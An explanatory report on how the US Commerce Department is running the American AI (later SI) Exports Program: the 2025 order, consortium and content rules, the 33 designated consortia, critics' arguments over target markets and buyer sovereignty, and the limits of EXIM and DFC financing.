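# The American AI Exports Program: how the US Commerce Department is carrying it out

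## The 2025 order and the steps Commerce has taken

The American AI Exports Program is a US government program that promotes foreign sales of complete packages of American artificial intelligence, from data center chips to the applications a ministry or hospital might use. President Donald Trump ordered it on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320 and assigned it to the Department of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick. Private companies offer and sell the packages. The government chooses which ones to recommend, presents them to foreign buyers through its trade diplomats, and can give them priority at the federal agencies that license and finance exports. Commerce named the first 33 groups of companies on 16 November 2026.

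### What the order asked for

Trump signed the order alongside his AI Action Plan, the administration's general statement of AI policy, which already outlined the export program. *Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes the passage. Under the plan, Commerce would collect proposals from industry and choose among them. The State Department and federal trade-finance agencies would then help close deals that met security requirements approved by the US government.

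The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Its stated policy is both to extend American leadership in AI and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". A sale that serves one aim usually serves the other, but a sale to a buyer who would have chosen American chips anyway adds to exports without reducing anyone's dependence on a rival. Much of the later argument over the program is about which aim Commerce serves when it backs a particular package.

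Commerce had 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to "establish and implement" the program. It also had to issue a public call for proposals, set a deadline no more than 90 days after the call, and consider proposals as they arrived. Companies had to name their target countries or regions, explain in broad terms who would build, own and operate any data centers, list the federal help they wanted, and comply with US export controls and investment rules. The order included no new funding. Agencies were to use the loans, guarantees, insurance and feasibility studies that the law already allowed them to offer, within their existing budgets.

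### Packages, consortia and designations

"Stack" is engineers' shorthand for layers of technology that rest on one another. A full-stack package, in the order's sense, is one offer covering five of them:

- hardware and cloud services, meaning chips, servers, storage and networking;
- the data pipelines and labeling systems that prepare information for a model;
- the AI models themselves;
- measures to keep those models secure;
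- applications for a particular use, such as farming or health care.

The phrase still caused a great deal of confusion inside and outside government about what Commerce wanted, according to *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional.

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one example, a package from the business software company Salesforce that Commerce later chose. It runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, and uses Informatica for data governance. The models come from Salesforce and other firms, and customers use them through Agentforce, a platform for AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). Kendall Collins, who runs Salesforce's government cloud business, is leading the bid.

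Few companies make all five layers, so the order calls for proposals from consortia, groups of companies that offer a package together. The International Trade Administration (ITA), Commerce's export-promotion arm, runs the program, and its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives the fullest account of how consortia work. ITA does not require a particular legal structure or set a minimum or maximum number of members. Every consortium must have one anchor member, a US company that leads the group, files the proposal and deals with Commerce on its behalf. A company may belong to several consortia and have a different role in each. Members get no exemption from antitrust law for working together, and they bear the cost of applying.

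If Lutnick approves a proposal, the package receives a designation and joins what Commerce calls a menu for foreign buyers. ITA promised designated packages "one or more" of four benefits: introductions to foreign governments, a place at official events, priority when BIS reviews a related export licence, and priority referral to the agencies that lend or insure. It will provide them only when officials judge that the help is in the US interest. ITA did not guarantee a loan, a licence or a buyer, and it kept the right to support a competing consortium or a company outside the program. Press accounts have tended to overstate these commitments. Stan, for instance, writes that chosen packages get faster export control reviews, but the call offers priority consideration as far as law and agency procedure permit.

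The most advanced chips cannot go to many destinations without an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled product abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences, while a different arm of Commerce promotes exports, so a consortium can be on the menu and still be unable to ship. In the week of the designations, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to five more countries.

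### Who does what

Lutnick chooses the packages. The order requires him to consult the secretaries of State, Energy and Defense (since renamed War) and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Michael Kratsios, but it gives none of them a veto. In July 2026, the International Trade Administration repeated this arrangement in its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, which said other agencies would give their views before the Secretary issued the final determinations.

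The Commerce Secretary draws up the list of export packages but does not control federal financing for them. Trump put the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies chaired by the Secretary of State, in charge of coordinating that financing. He also made the Secretary of State responsible for a single government-wide strategy on AI exports. A consortium that wants a loan therefore has to persuade a second agency, which applies its own lending standards.

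Two officials run the program day to day at the International Trade Administration (ITA). William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, signed both the request for public comment and the call for proposals. The other official is David Fogel, an assistant secretary. Both were new to their posts. According to the ITA's *Press Releases*, Kimmitt was sworn in on 8 August 2025, sixteen days after the order, and Fogel on 16 October, five days before the order's deadline. The US Department of Commerce says on the program's website that an "AI Exports Team" reviews proposals.

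Proposals go first to the National AI Center, which the April 2026 call made the point of intake and coordination. The International Trade Administration's web page *National SI Center* (2026), which uses the Center's present name, describes it more broadly as the "primary national gateway" for exporting the technology. When the page was last revised, on 2 October 2026, it still described Commerce as "establishing" the Center, three months after the first round of applications had closed.

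Lutnick's public statements about the program are short and general. When the call opened, he said in the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that full-stack exports would strengthen the economy and national security, deepen ties with allies, and ensure that "the future of AI is led by the United States". When he announced the designations in November, he called the country "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation". Neither statement gives a sales figure or a number of countries that could be used to judge whether the program had worked.

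### From the order to the call

On 21 October 2025, the last day the order allowed, Commerce announced that it was implementing the program and opened a consultation. The International Trade Administration issued a request for information, *American AI Exports Program* (2025), with 28 questions for companies, trade associations, potential foreign buyers and anyone else who wanted to reply. Answers were due by 28 November.

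Much was still undecided when ITA asked its questions. It asked whether the five layers needed clarifying, and what difficulties a group of companies might have in covering them all. It asked whether every consortium should have a lead company, whether a foreign country's "national champion" might join one, and whether the government should certify some foreign states or firms as "trusted partners". It also asked which countries should come first, and what it would gain or lose by selecting many consortia instead of a few. The call that followed settled several of these points. It required a lead company, allowed foreign national champions by exception, and set no limit on the number of packages.

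On 17 November Commerce extended the comment period, citing industry requests. SEMI, the chip-making industry's trade association, responded on 13 December, two weeks after the original closing date. Commerce announced the call for proposals three months later, on 16 March 2026, in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Kimmitt linked the call to the administration's broader claim that American leadership in AI depends on being able to export it to allies. The portal was open from 1 April to 30 June, the full 90 days the order allowed for proposals.

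The call opened 162 days late, counting from the order's 21 October deadline for the program. The order set no separate date for the call, and Commerce could fairly say that it met the deadline, since ITA wrote in its October notice that it had already established the program. But the order required Commerce to "establish and implement" the program, and a program for designating packages does very little until companies can submit them.

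Commerce spent some of that time on a consultation the order had not required, and some on an extension companies had asked for. If it had issued the call in October, basic matters such as who may lead a consortium would also have been unsettled. The consultation explains the weeks up to mid-December well, but it explains the following months less well, since the comments were in and the 90 days were long past.

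### Seventy-eight applications, thirty-three consortia

On 6 July 2026 ITA reported that companies had submitted 78 applications. The news agency IANS, in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), quoted Fogel as saying the number was three times what officials had expected. Fogel described the contest as "a race America has to win".

The high number is evidence that companies want the government's backing. It is weaker evidence of demand abroad, because applicants did not have to identify a foreign buyer and letters of intent from customers were optional.

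According to the same IANS report, officials warned that Commerce and the State Department were short of the staff they needed for their growing work in commercial diplomacy. The shortage could hurt this program at two stages. Reviewers had three times as much to read as expected, and diplomats abroad would then have to present the chosen packages to buyers, explain them and follow up, without which selection would be worth little.

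The review ran past its own timetable, whether or not staffing was the cause. In the call, ITA said it intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within 60 calendar days after that. For a proposal that arrived on the final day, those periods ended on about 19 September. Commerce announced its choices on 16 November, 58 days later. ITA had also said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis, so a consortium that applied on the first day might have hoped for an answer by about 20 June.

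These were intentions, though, and the 60-day period began only when ITA judged a proposal complete. Reviewers could ask for more information before that, so the overrun may be smaller for some applicants. Some may also have known the result before the public did, because ITA had promised to notify every applicant in writing, successful or not.

By the time of the announcement, the program had a new name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). So the American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program, and the National AI Center became the National SI Center.

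The 33 consortia making offers to foreign buyers have fewer than 33 lead companies, because several companies lead more than one. In a report for the Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), IANS counted 19 distinct lead companies, or "anchors", on Commerce's published list. They include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

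The 33 packages equal about 42 percent of the applications and exceed the number of proposals Commerce had expected to receive. The call did not provide for ranking proposals. ITA said it would designate any eligible proposal it found to be in the national interest. The call also allowed unsuccessful groups to revise and resubmit their proposals, so the list may grow.

A second route opened for applications on 30 November, for consortia formed around a single foreign deal that supply only the layers it needs. Designation under either route is not an export contract, and so far the 33 packages show only what American companies are offering.

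Large chip sales are meanwhile going ahead outside the program. In late November, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reported an agreement with Qatar's government that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American semiconductors. Commerce's summary attributes the deal to a partnership between the two governments and does not mention the program. The sale fits the order's aims, but on that evidence it would be a mistake to count it as the program's first success.

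The administration holds that officially backed packages will spread American technology and keep rivals out. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, share that goal but want Commerce to use the program for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Other supporters want more public money behind the packages or firmer security terms attached to them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for example, recommends baseline safeguards wherever a package gives a foreign country direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power. Some doubt that foreign governments will trust an offer that leaves them dependent on Washington, whatever is in the package.

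## What a package must contain, and the dispute over the design

The April 2026 call for proposals turned a short presidential order into rules that companies could use to check their compliance. Some rules are firm, such as the one barring companies based in a country of concern from joining a consortium. Others, including the rule on American hardware, mainly affect the chances of approval. Critics have focused on what the International Trade Administration left open, especially which countries should receive the packages.

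### The rules, layer by layer

The call covered pre-set consortia, which are standing teams that offer a complete package to a market without needing a particular buyer. Each consortium must offer something in all five layers, even if its customers later buy only one or two. In each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. One member can cover several layers, and ITA promised to read the definitions of the layers broadly so that companies could propose products they can deploy.

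The anchor member must have its legal home and main place of business in the United States. An American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot be the anchor. The anchor must also affirm that it has sold abroad and can manage delivery in several countries, which excludes a startup with only American customers.

The rules on who may supply a layer vary. The package from Salesforce, as Stan describes it, fits them like this:

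| Layer | Main rule on suppliers | Salesforce's package |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Commerce favors at least 51 percent US content by value | Hyperforce, a cloud architecture on US infrastructure |
| Data pipelines | No company from a country of concern | Informatica |
| AI models | Americans own at least 51 percent of the model's owner; easier test for open-weight models | Salesforce's xGen models and other firms' models |
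| Security | No company from a country of concern | No product named |
| Applications | No company from a country of concern | Agentforce |

The gap in the security row comes from a press account, though every proposal had to describe its privacy and security measures. The first row matters more for understanding the program. Salesforce is a software company, so its place on the list means a full-stack export need not involve building a data center abroad. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) had asked Commerce to accept American-run cloud services. It argued that these services start faster than new data centers and let the operator check customers and cut off misuse.

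ITA judges hardware by where its manufacturing value arises, so an American brand on a server is not enough. US content includes American parts, American assembly and services connected with manufacturing. If US content makes up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, Commerce presumes the package meets this part of the national interest test.

In an example with invented figures, a consortium offers $400 million of hardware, of which $180 million, or 45 percent, is US content. The presumption requires 51 percent, or $204 million, so the consortium is $24 million short. It could replace $24 million of foreign content with American content, or it could add about $49 million of American hardware. The second amount is larger because added hardware also raises the total.

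The consortium could also apply with the package as it stands. The International Trade Administration's selection rules don't automatically disqualify a package below 51 percent or automatically entitle one above it to designation. But another passage of the call treats the hardware and model rules as requirements, and links exceptions to the special rule for foreign "national champions". It is therefore unclear what chance an applicant at 45 percent would have.

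US persons must own and control at least 51 percent of the entity that holds a model's intellectual property. ITA relaxed this rule for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A foreign company may own such a model if a qualifying American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. An American firm could build a package around a French open-weight model, but not a Chinese one.

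Foreign firms from friendly countries can supply data tools, security or applications as ordinary members. A foreign firm that wants to be the largest hardware supplier, or to supply its own closed model, needs an exception as a National Champion Enterprise. The consortium must request the exception and explain why the firm's inclusion serves American interests. The exception covers only the firm's home country. The essay *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* gives the example of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which could have this status in a package for the Emirates but not in one for Egypt or India.

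These foreign firms are different from the American "AI national champions" in press reports from November 2026, because an American company cannot be a National Champion Enterprise under the call. Stan mentions reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would receive the "AI national champion" title. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) attributes a similar story, about more than two dozen firms, to the Wall Street Journal.

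### How Commerce chooses, and what a designation is worth

Each applicant chooses its target markets. It must name at least one country or regional bloc, identify the foreign competition there, and argue that its offer would advance US interests. Commerce then weighs compliance with the rules, the contribution to the order's goals, national security, and the package's cybersecurity. It has no scoring formula and can weight these factors differently for each proposal.

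Winter-Levy and Tawil point out that the call explains all four factors in fewer than 70 words. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* finds that the call uses "national interest" in four different ways without defining it. It is the test for designating a package, the test for admitting a National Champion Enterprise, a subject the applicant must write about, and the standard for accepting a target market. A firm could satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a Gulf company might pose a security risk in a country that Washington badly wants to win over, and the call does not explain how Commerce would resolve that conflict.

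Each benefit of designation comes with a limit:

| What a designated package may receive | What ITA does not guarantee |
|---|---|
| Introductions to foreign officials and advocacy on particular deals | Any specific form of advocacy, or that a buyer will choose the package |
| A place at program events | Exclusive support; Commerce may also help a rival |
| Priority review of related export licence applications | Approval of a licence |
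| Priority referral to federal financing agencies | Loans, insurance, technical assistance or other federal support |

### The case for leaving the choices to industry

Companies usually know more than officials do about who will buy and what they can use. IFP recounts that in May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, with significant backing from the American and Kenyan governments, partly to showcase American leadership. By September 2025 construction had reportedly not begun, in part because there was too little commercial demand. Microsoft was part of the plan, so companies misjudge demand too, but the episode shows the risk of backing a project for its diplomatic value when it has too few customers.

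An open menu also spares Commerce from picking one American company over another, because it can list several competing packages and let the buyer decide. Discretion is practical too, because a small system for a health ministry would be hard to compare with a huge data center for a Gulf investor on a fixed scoring sheet.

Supporters of the full-stack requirement also argue that incomplete offers fail. In the Washington Examiner article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026), Matthew Rose, who runs corporate and government affairs at Snowflake, writes that a foreign hospital may buy a diagnostic model but get nothing from it without labeled data, trained clinicians and a link to its existing records. The next seller with a complete offer then takes the market, he argues. He describes China's offer, across roughly 80 countries, as affordable, integrated and financed. The hospital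 example is plausible, though Snowflake has an interest in this view because it sells data infrastructure and now leads a designated consortium.

Rose is less convincing on favoritism. Rose concedes that American export promotion has too often served well-connected firms, and the consortium requirement is supposed to prevent this because no company can qualify alone. But the call sets no minimum number of members, and a group of well-connected companies poses as much risk as a single one. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* suggests a more direct remedy, which is for Commerce to publish its reasons for each designation in general terms, leaving out commercial secrets, so that Congress and foreign governments could judge them. This would preserve Commerce's discretion and add little burden.

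### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Public support is most useful when it changes an outcome, which economists call additionality. Winter-Levy and Tawil doubt that the program will have much of it. A company that chooses its own markets has good reason to name places where it already has customers and expects to close a sale, which are also where it needs the government least. It is likely to give lower priority to contested markets in Africa or Latin America, where diplomatic help or a loan might decide a sale.

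The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had urged Commerce in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) to concentrate scarce resources on "swing markets", countries that may attract too little private investment given their strategic importance and economic potential. IFP went further and drew up a list of countries with economies above $150 billion, populations above 50 million and substantial Chinese influence over their technology, leaving out close American allies and adversaries. Eleven countries remained, and IFP would give priority to nine of them. The cutoffs are debatable, but the exercise shows that Commerce could write such a list.

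The critics' main evidence is a deal in South Korea, where the American company Reflection AI and the retail group Shinsegae plan a 250-megawatt data center. Winter-Levy and Tawil call it the first project marketed as part of the program, and point out that South Korea is a close ally that already buys from American suppliers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, according to a note in *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, the Korean press described the deal as a program project but the US government did not explicitly do so. The deal also came before the first designations, so it cannot show how Commerce selects packages.

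Commerce partly answers this in the call. A proposal generally has a stronger case if demand exists in its market and if American engagement could sway a buyer who is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The second condition is close to an additionality test, but *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* objects that it fits many markets and so doesn't help choose among them. The first condition, proven demand, may lead companies back to their existing customers. Commerce also kept the power to designate a package for any foreign market. The order asked for "specific target countries or regional blocks", as Commerce's October 2025 notice put it (Federal Register, 2025), but the call also accepts packages with a global market.

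Commerce may have other reasons for not naming countries. It may want to build a catalog of packages first and set priorities later, or it may be wary of angering allies again after the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that sorted countries into groups for chip exports. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* rejects both reasons. It argues that a catalog built before the strategy will reflect the companies' priorities, and that a country has little reason to resent being named as one whose business Washington wants. The second argument has been harder to make since November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a new chip licence requirement on Brazil and Indonesia, two of the countries IFP would put first.

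The 33 packages could provide a better test, because every applicant had to name its markets. But neither Stan nor IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) lists those markets, and they are hard to infer from the names of the lead companies. Salesforce, for example, reports that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The objection has some force if Salesforce's package is aimed at the same governments, but if it is aimed at new ones, that experience could make the company a good candidate for help.

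Even a full list of markets would not show which deals needed support. ITA asks companies only which kinds of federal help would be most useful, while Winter-Levy and Tawil want each company to identify the obstacle blocking a deal and explain how the program would remove it. They acknowledge that their standard poses a difficulty, because deals that would not happen without the government are the ones most likely to have no sustainable business behind them.

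The objection is strongest where the program uses something scarce. Adding a package to an uncapped menu uses few resources, even if the company would have made the sale anyway. But an ambassador's time or a federal loan that goes to one package is unavailable to others. Commerce could keep its broad menu and still apply a strict test before it asks diplomats or lenders to act, which is close to what CNAS recommended.

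### Smaller offers and the on-demand route

Many buyers do not want a whole stack. IFP notes that developing countries may need something small, such as an "AI in a box" that combines hardware and software and can run without an internet connection. Chinese companies already sell such products, mostly at home. IFP wanted Commerce to accept boxed systems without requiring data center storage, and to let American companies apply without a consortium when no foreign firm was involved. Forming a consortium requires negotiating who leads, who pays and who is liable, which burdens small firms most. CNAS also asked for a flexible, modular approach to eligibility.

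Both made these requests before the call, and ITA partly granted them. Because there is no minimum membership and no rule against one member covering several layers, a large company may be able to supply nearly everything itself. Buyers can also take single layers from the menu. But a specialist with one excellent crop-disease application still has to find partners for the other four layers, and an anchor willing to lead, before it can get on the menu.

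The program's second route, for on-demand consortia, removes much of that problem because a group formed for one deal supplies only the layers that deal requires. If a ministry wants the crop-disease application and already has a cloud provider, the consortium doesn't have to include chips in its bid.

The on-demand track helps less with finding customers. A pre-set consortium can ask American diplomats to present its package before any buyer has shown interest, but an on-demand group needs a specific opportunity to organize around, which a small firm with no contacts abroad may not have. Winter-Levy and Tawil still prefer the on-demand track unless Commerce develops a clearer strategy for the pre-set one. With a specific deal, Commerce can ask what stands in the way and whether federal help would remove it. Those questions matter even more for on-demand proposals than for pre-set ones, because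 a deal that is already well advanced is more likely to close without help.

### How much say buyers get

A foreign government can decline a package, or buy only some layers, but it has no formal role in deciding what the program offers. For governments that want control over their own AI, this is a serious weakness.

Governments differ on what they mean by control. In CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri quote the Trump administration's definition, "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology", and doubt that foreign governments will accept it. Honduras speaks of national ownership of its data, while Britain's AI minister wants enough leverage to guarantee access. In February 2026 delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign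 technology platforms, which no American package could provide.

Much of this comes from two fears, that Washington could read a country's data and that it could switch off a service the country relies on. Winter-Levy and Tawil give France as an example of the first. Its government put a national health database on Microsoft's cloud and, after years of controversy over possible American access, moved it to a domestic vendor. They worry that a package with official US backing would be an even easier target for opponents.

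The administration recognizes the concern. According to IFP, Michael Kratsios told a meeting of Asia-Pacific governments in August 2025 that Washington wanted them to have AI sovereignty and data privacy. The call never uses the word "sovereignty", but its rules allow several remedies.

Local partners are the easiest to arrange. In Honduras, the Californian firm MeetKai worked through Hondutel, the state telecom company, and gained access to government that it would have struggled to get alone. CNAS wants Commerce to favor proposals with credible local partners when considering financial support. For now, applicants can choose whether to describe such partners. A local firm that installs and maintains an American system gains work and skills, but not necessarily any control over the system.

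Open-weight models go further, because a government can run a copy on its own machines and keep using it if relations with Washington worsen. These models usually perform somewhat worse than the best closed ones, and the American developer loses revenue and the ability to stop misuse. The government may still need American chips to run the model. ITA's easier ownership test at least allows consortia to offer open-weight models.

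The National Champion rule gives a foreign company a central role, but only if its country has a company able to fill it, so the rule suits the Emirates far better than Honduras. Washington also decides who qualifies, and the home-country limit prevents neighboring states from jointly backing one regional champion. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* says it makes sense to stop a foreign firm from expanding under American diplomatic cover, but notes that the limit would exclude arrangements such as Microsoft and G42's plans for Africa and Central Asia.

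CNAS recommends addressing the fear of spying with confidential computing, which protects data during processing so that even the cloud provider cannot see it. This costs more than ordinary cloud service, and CNAS suggests that federal financing could cover part of the difference for sensitive work in health, finance or defense. Confidential computing does not address the fear of being cut off, because the provider still runs the machines.

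Keeping all data at home also has risks. In March 2021 a fire at a data center in Strasbourg, France, destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no backup elsewhere. More recently, Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centers in the Emirates, where local rules had limited backups abroad. Scanlon and Chilukuri conclude that American companies should market the ability to keep services running in a crisis as a form of sovereignty. Their argument for backups is good, but a government that fears American pressure may prefer to keep them with a non-American provider.

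None of these remedies lets the buyer set the terms at the start. To allow that, Winter-Levy and Tawil propose that Commerce and the US Trade and Development Agency, which pays for early project studies, turn a foreign partner's needs into a written request. American companies would compete to meet it, and the partner would choose. Winter-Levy and Tawil would reserve this process for a few important deals because in many countries visible US government involvement can itself put buyers off.

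## What EXIM, DFC and other agencies can add

Commerce has no fund of its own for the program, so it can only refer a consortium to the agencies that lend and insure. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these referrals must be "consistent with applicable requirements of those agencies".

Most of the money would come from two agencies. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) helps foreign buyers pay for American exports. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends to, invests in and insures projects abroad, mainly in poorer countries. The much smaller US Trade and Development Agency pays for early studies.

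### From referral to financing

The State Department-led Economic Diplomacy Action Group coordinates these agencies but does not lend money itself. The tools it can draw on include loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the 2025 order.

Suppose a consortium wants to sell a data center and hospital software to a West African government that is unsure how much computing power it needs. The Trade and Development Agency could pay for a study to find out. EXIM could then lend the government money to buy the American equipment, or guarantee a commercial bank's loan. DFC could buy a share of the local company that will run the center, or insure its owners against seizure. Any of the three agencies could refuse, even if Commerce supports the package.

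The Trade and Development Agency had a budget of only $87 million in 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. It also brings foreign buyers to the United States to meet suppliers. IFP cites the agency's audited figure of $231 in American exports for every dollar it spent in fiscal 2024. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the studies, because a sale also depends on the product, the price and the financing. In an attempt to isolate EXIM's effect, research cited by the America First Policy Institute puts the gain at $4.50 in exports per dollar. Still, a study costs little and could stop a government from ordering a data center it cannot fill.

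### EXIM's ExportSI Initiative

EXIM is a government-owned corporation that charges fees for its services and has the full backing of the US Treasury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026), its charter requires a "reasonable assurance of repayment" and requires EXIM to supplement private lenders, not compete with them. EXIM may ask applicants for evidence that they face foreign competition or cannot get commercial financing at competitive rates. It can therefore check whether a deal needs government help. Critics say Commerce does not check this firmly enough when it selects packages. Lutnick is a non-voting member of EXIM's board.

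EXIM's board approved the ExportAI Initiative, now called the ExportSI Initiative, by three votes to none on 21 May 2026 (Fang and Fu 2026, *US Export Credit Agency Passes AI Initiative*). In its launch announcement, EXIM (2026) mentioned "potentially billions in financing" but set no amount aside.

The initiative builds on a 2019 mandate from Congress, which told EXIM to reserve at least $27 billion, or 20 percent of its total financing authority, for countering Chinese export subsidies and supporting advanced industries. AI is one of those industries, but the reserve also covers others, including semiconductors, quantum computing and renewable energy.

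The kind of help EXIM offers depends on how long the buyer needs to repay. It offers insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* gives cloud systems and cybersecurity tools as examples of medium-term deals, and the construction of a foreign data center as an example of a long-term one.

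A guarantee is a promise to repay the lender if the buyer does not, so the lender usually charges a lower interest rate. In a hypothetical case, a bank might charge a buyer 9 percent on a $100 million loan, but only 6 percent if EXIM guarantees it. The buyer would save $3 million in the first year, minus EXIM's fee. That could decide a close contest between two suppliers, but it would not make a project viable if it had no customers.

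EXIM also now lets exporters provide a simpler statement of where their goods came from, instead of going through a detailed certification process. This should speed up deals, but it also means EXIM relies more heavily on what exporters tell it.

The change in how EXIM treats foreign content may be worth more. EXIM uses American content as a rough measure of American jobs, and normally reduces its support as the foreign share of an order rises. This is a problem for AI hardware, because American companies design many advanced chips but have them made in Taiwan. Under the initiative, EXIM can count some of the foreign content when Commerce has designated the technology.

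EXIM's web page on the initiative gives an example in which this adds more than $80 million, or roughly a third more support. That implies an increase from about $240 million to about $320 million. The page does not break the deal down, but an order with $240 million of American content and $80 million of eligible foreign content would fit. Leaving aside any down payment, the buyer would previously have had to finance the foreign part elsewhere, whereas EXIM could now support the whole order.

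The buyer still has to repay the extra $80 million if it comes as a loan. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of looser content rules say the rules reflect global supply chains and help EXIM compete with foreign agencies, while opponents say they weaken EXIM's support for American workers. Both sides can be right about the same deal, since $80 million of foreign parts may make it possible to sell $240 million of American ones.

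This rule also gives designated consortia a more concrete benefit than a referral. A designated consortium may be able to offer its customer a larger loan than an undesignated competitor selling similar equipment. The advantage may be smaller than EXIM's example suggests, because the 2019 mandate already came with a more flexible content policy.

EXIM's list of eligible technologies includes chips and servers, but a consortium that sells controlled chips also needs an export licence. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that Commerce would have to approve the specific licences before the parties could sign a financing deal. A delay at BIS would therefore also delay the loan.

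EXIM can also back computing projects outside the program. The Congressional Research Service mentions a $66 million guarantee for American exports to a data center in Côte d'Ivoire, without linking it to the program. Other deals have taken much longer, including a $4.7 billion loan for an energy project in Mozambique that stalled for four years amid political strife before EXIM moved ahead.

### What DFC can do

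Whereas EXIM's help is tied to American exports, DFC can lend to a project abroad, buy part of it, or insure its investors. IFP explains that DFC's political risk insurance covers expropriation, currency problems and conflict, and can draw in private money that would otherwise stay away. Investors might want such cover against military strikes like those on Amazon's data centers in the Emirates. DFC typically provides less than half of a project's funding, according to the America First Policy Institute, so a consortium still needs private investors.

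The BUILD Act, the 2018 law that created DFC, directs it to give priority to poorer countries, and richer ones face extra conditions. DFC therefore suits a package in Kenya or Honduras better than one in South Korea or the Gulf. This fits the advice from IFP and CNAS to concentrate help on contested markets.

DFC had little room for new commitments when Trump signed the order. IAPS put its limit at $60 billion in 2025, with $11 billion still available. Congress has since raised the limit to $205 billion over six years. Spread evenly, that would be about $34 billion a year, but the America First Policy Institute notes that DFC has never committed more than $12 billion in a year. When Congress renewed DFC's authority, it also asked the agency to focus on energy and critical minerals. There is no public sign so far of a DFC loan, investment or insurance policy for an AI deal under the program.

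### Is the money enough?

IFP estimated that EXIM and DFC together had about $305 billion to use over six years, and compared this with the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. The companies' plans have grown since then. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, a total of as much as $740 billion.

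The federal total also overstates the agencies' remaining capacity. IFP added EXIM's unused capacity to DFC's entire ceiling, although DFC already had about $49 billion in commitments under the old limit. EXIM has since approved a loan of up to $10 billion for Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals. If DFC's commitments and the EXIM loan all count against the ceilings, the remaining capacity is closer to $250 billion.

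| | EXIM | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ceiling | $135 billion | $205 billion |
| Approximate room left | $90 billion | $156 billion |
| Recent yearly activity | $8.7 billion approved in fiscal 2025 | At most $12 billion committed in any year |

The last row matters most for the next few years. At those rates, the two agencies would supply about $21 billion a year for all purposes combined, less than 3 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. But the companies spend much of their money inside the United States, so this comparison shows only that federal loans cannot drive the industry as a whole. It is little help in judging whether a loan could win a particular sale in Nigeria.

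AI exports also have to compete with other sectors for EXIM's financing. IFP cites signals from EXIM's leaders that they might put all of the bank's remaining capacity into energy and critical minerals. Those signals came before EXIM launched its AI initiative, but the bank's loan for Project Vault alone is larger than everything it approved in fiscal 2025.

The America First Policy Institute wants the president or Congress to make both agencies reserve up to a quarter of their limits, or about $75 billion by its estimate, for the program. A reserve would protect AI deals from being crowded out later, but it would not produce deals faster. Both agencies are far below their legal limits, and a quarter of their recent yearly activity is only about $5 billion. For now, they lack projects that they are able and willing to approve.

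The institute also suggests drawing on money from outside the two agencies. Japan and South Korea have promised at least $750 billion of investment under trade agreements with Washington, and Commerce could give companies in the program a share of the AI projects it funds. That might persuade more American firms to take part, but it would not help a foreign ministry pay for what it buys.

Alex Botting, a technology policy specialist, thinks the lenders are too cautious. Botting (2025) argues in *America's AI Export Strategy* that, for a limited period, Washington should back some loans that fall below normal commercial standards if the alternative is a Chinese foothold. Botting expects any losses to taxpayers to be small compared with the long-term cost of losing the market. The argument depends on the loan winning a sale from a Chinese competitor and on the project then succeeding, because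 a bankrupt data center would not give the United States a foothold.

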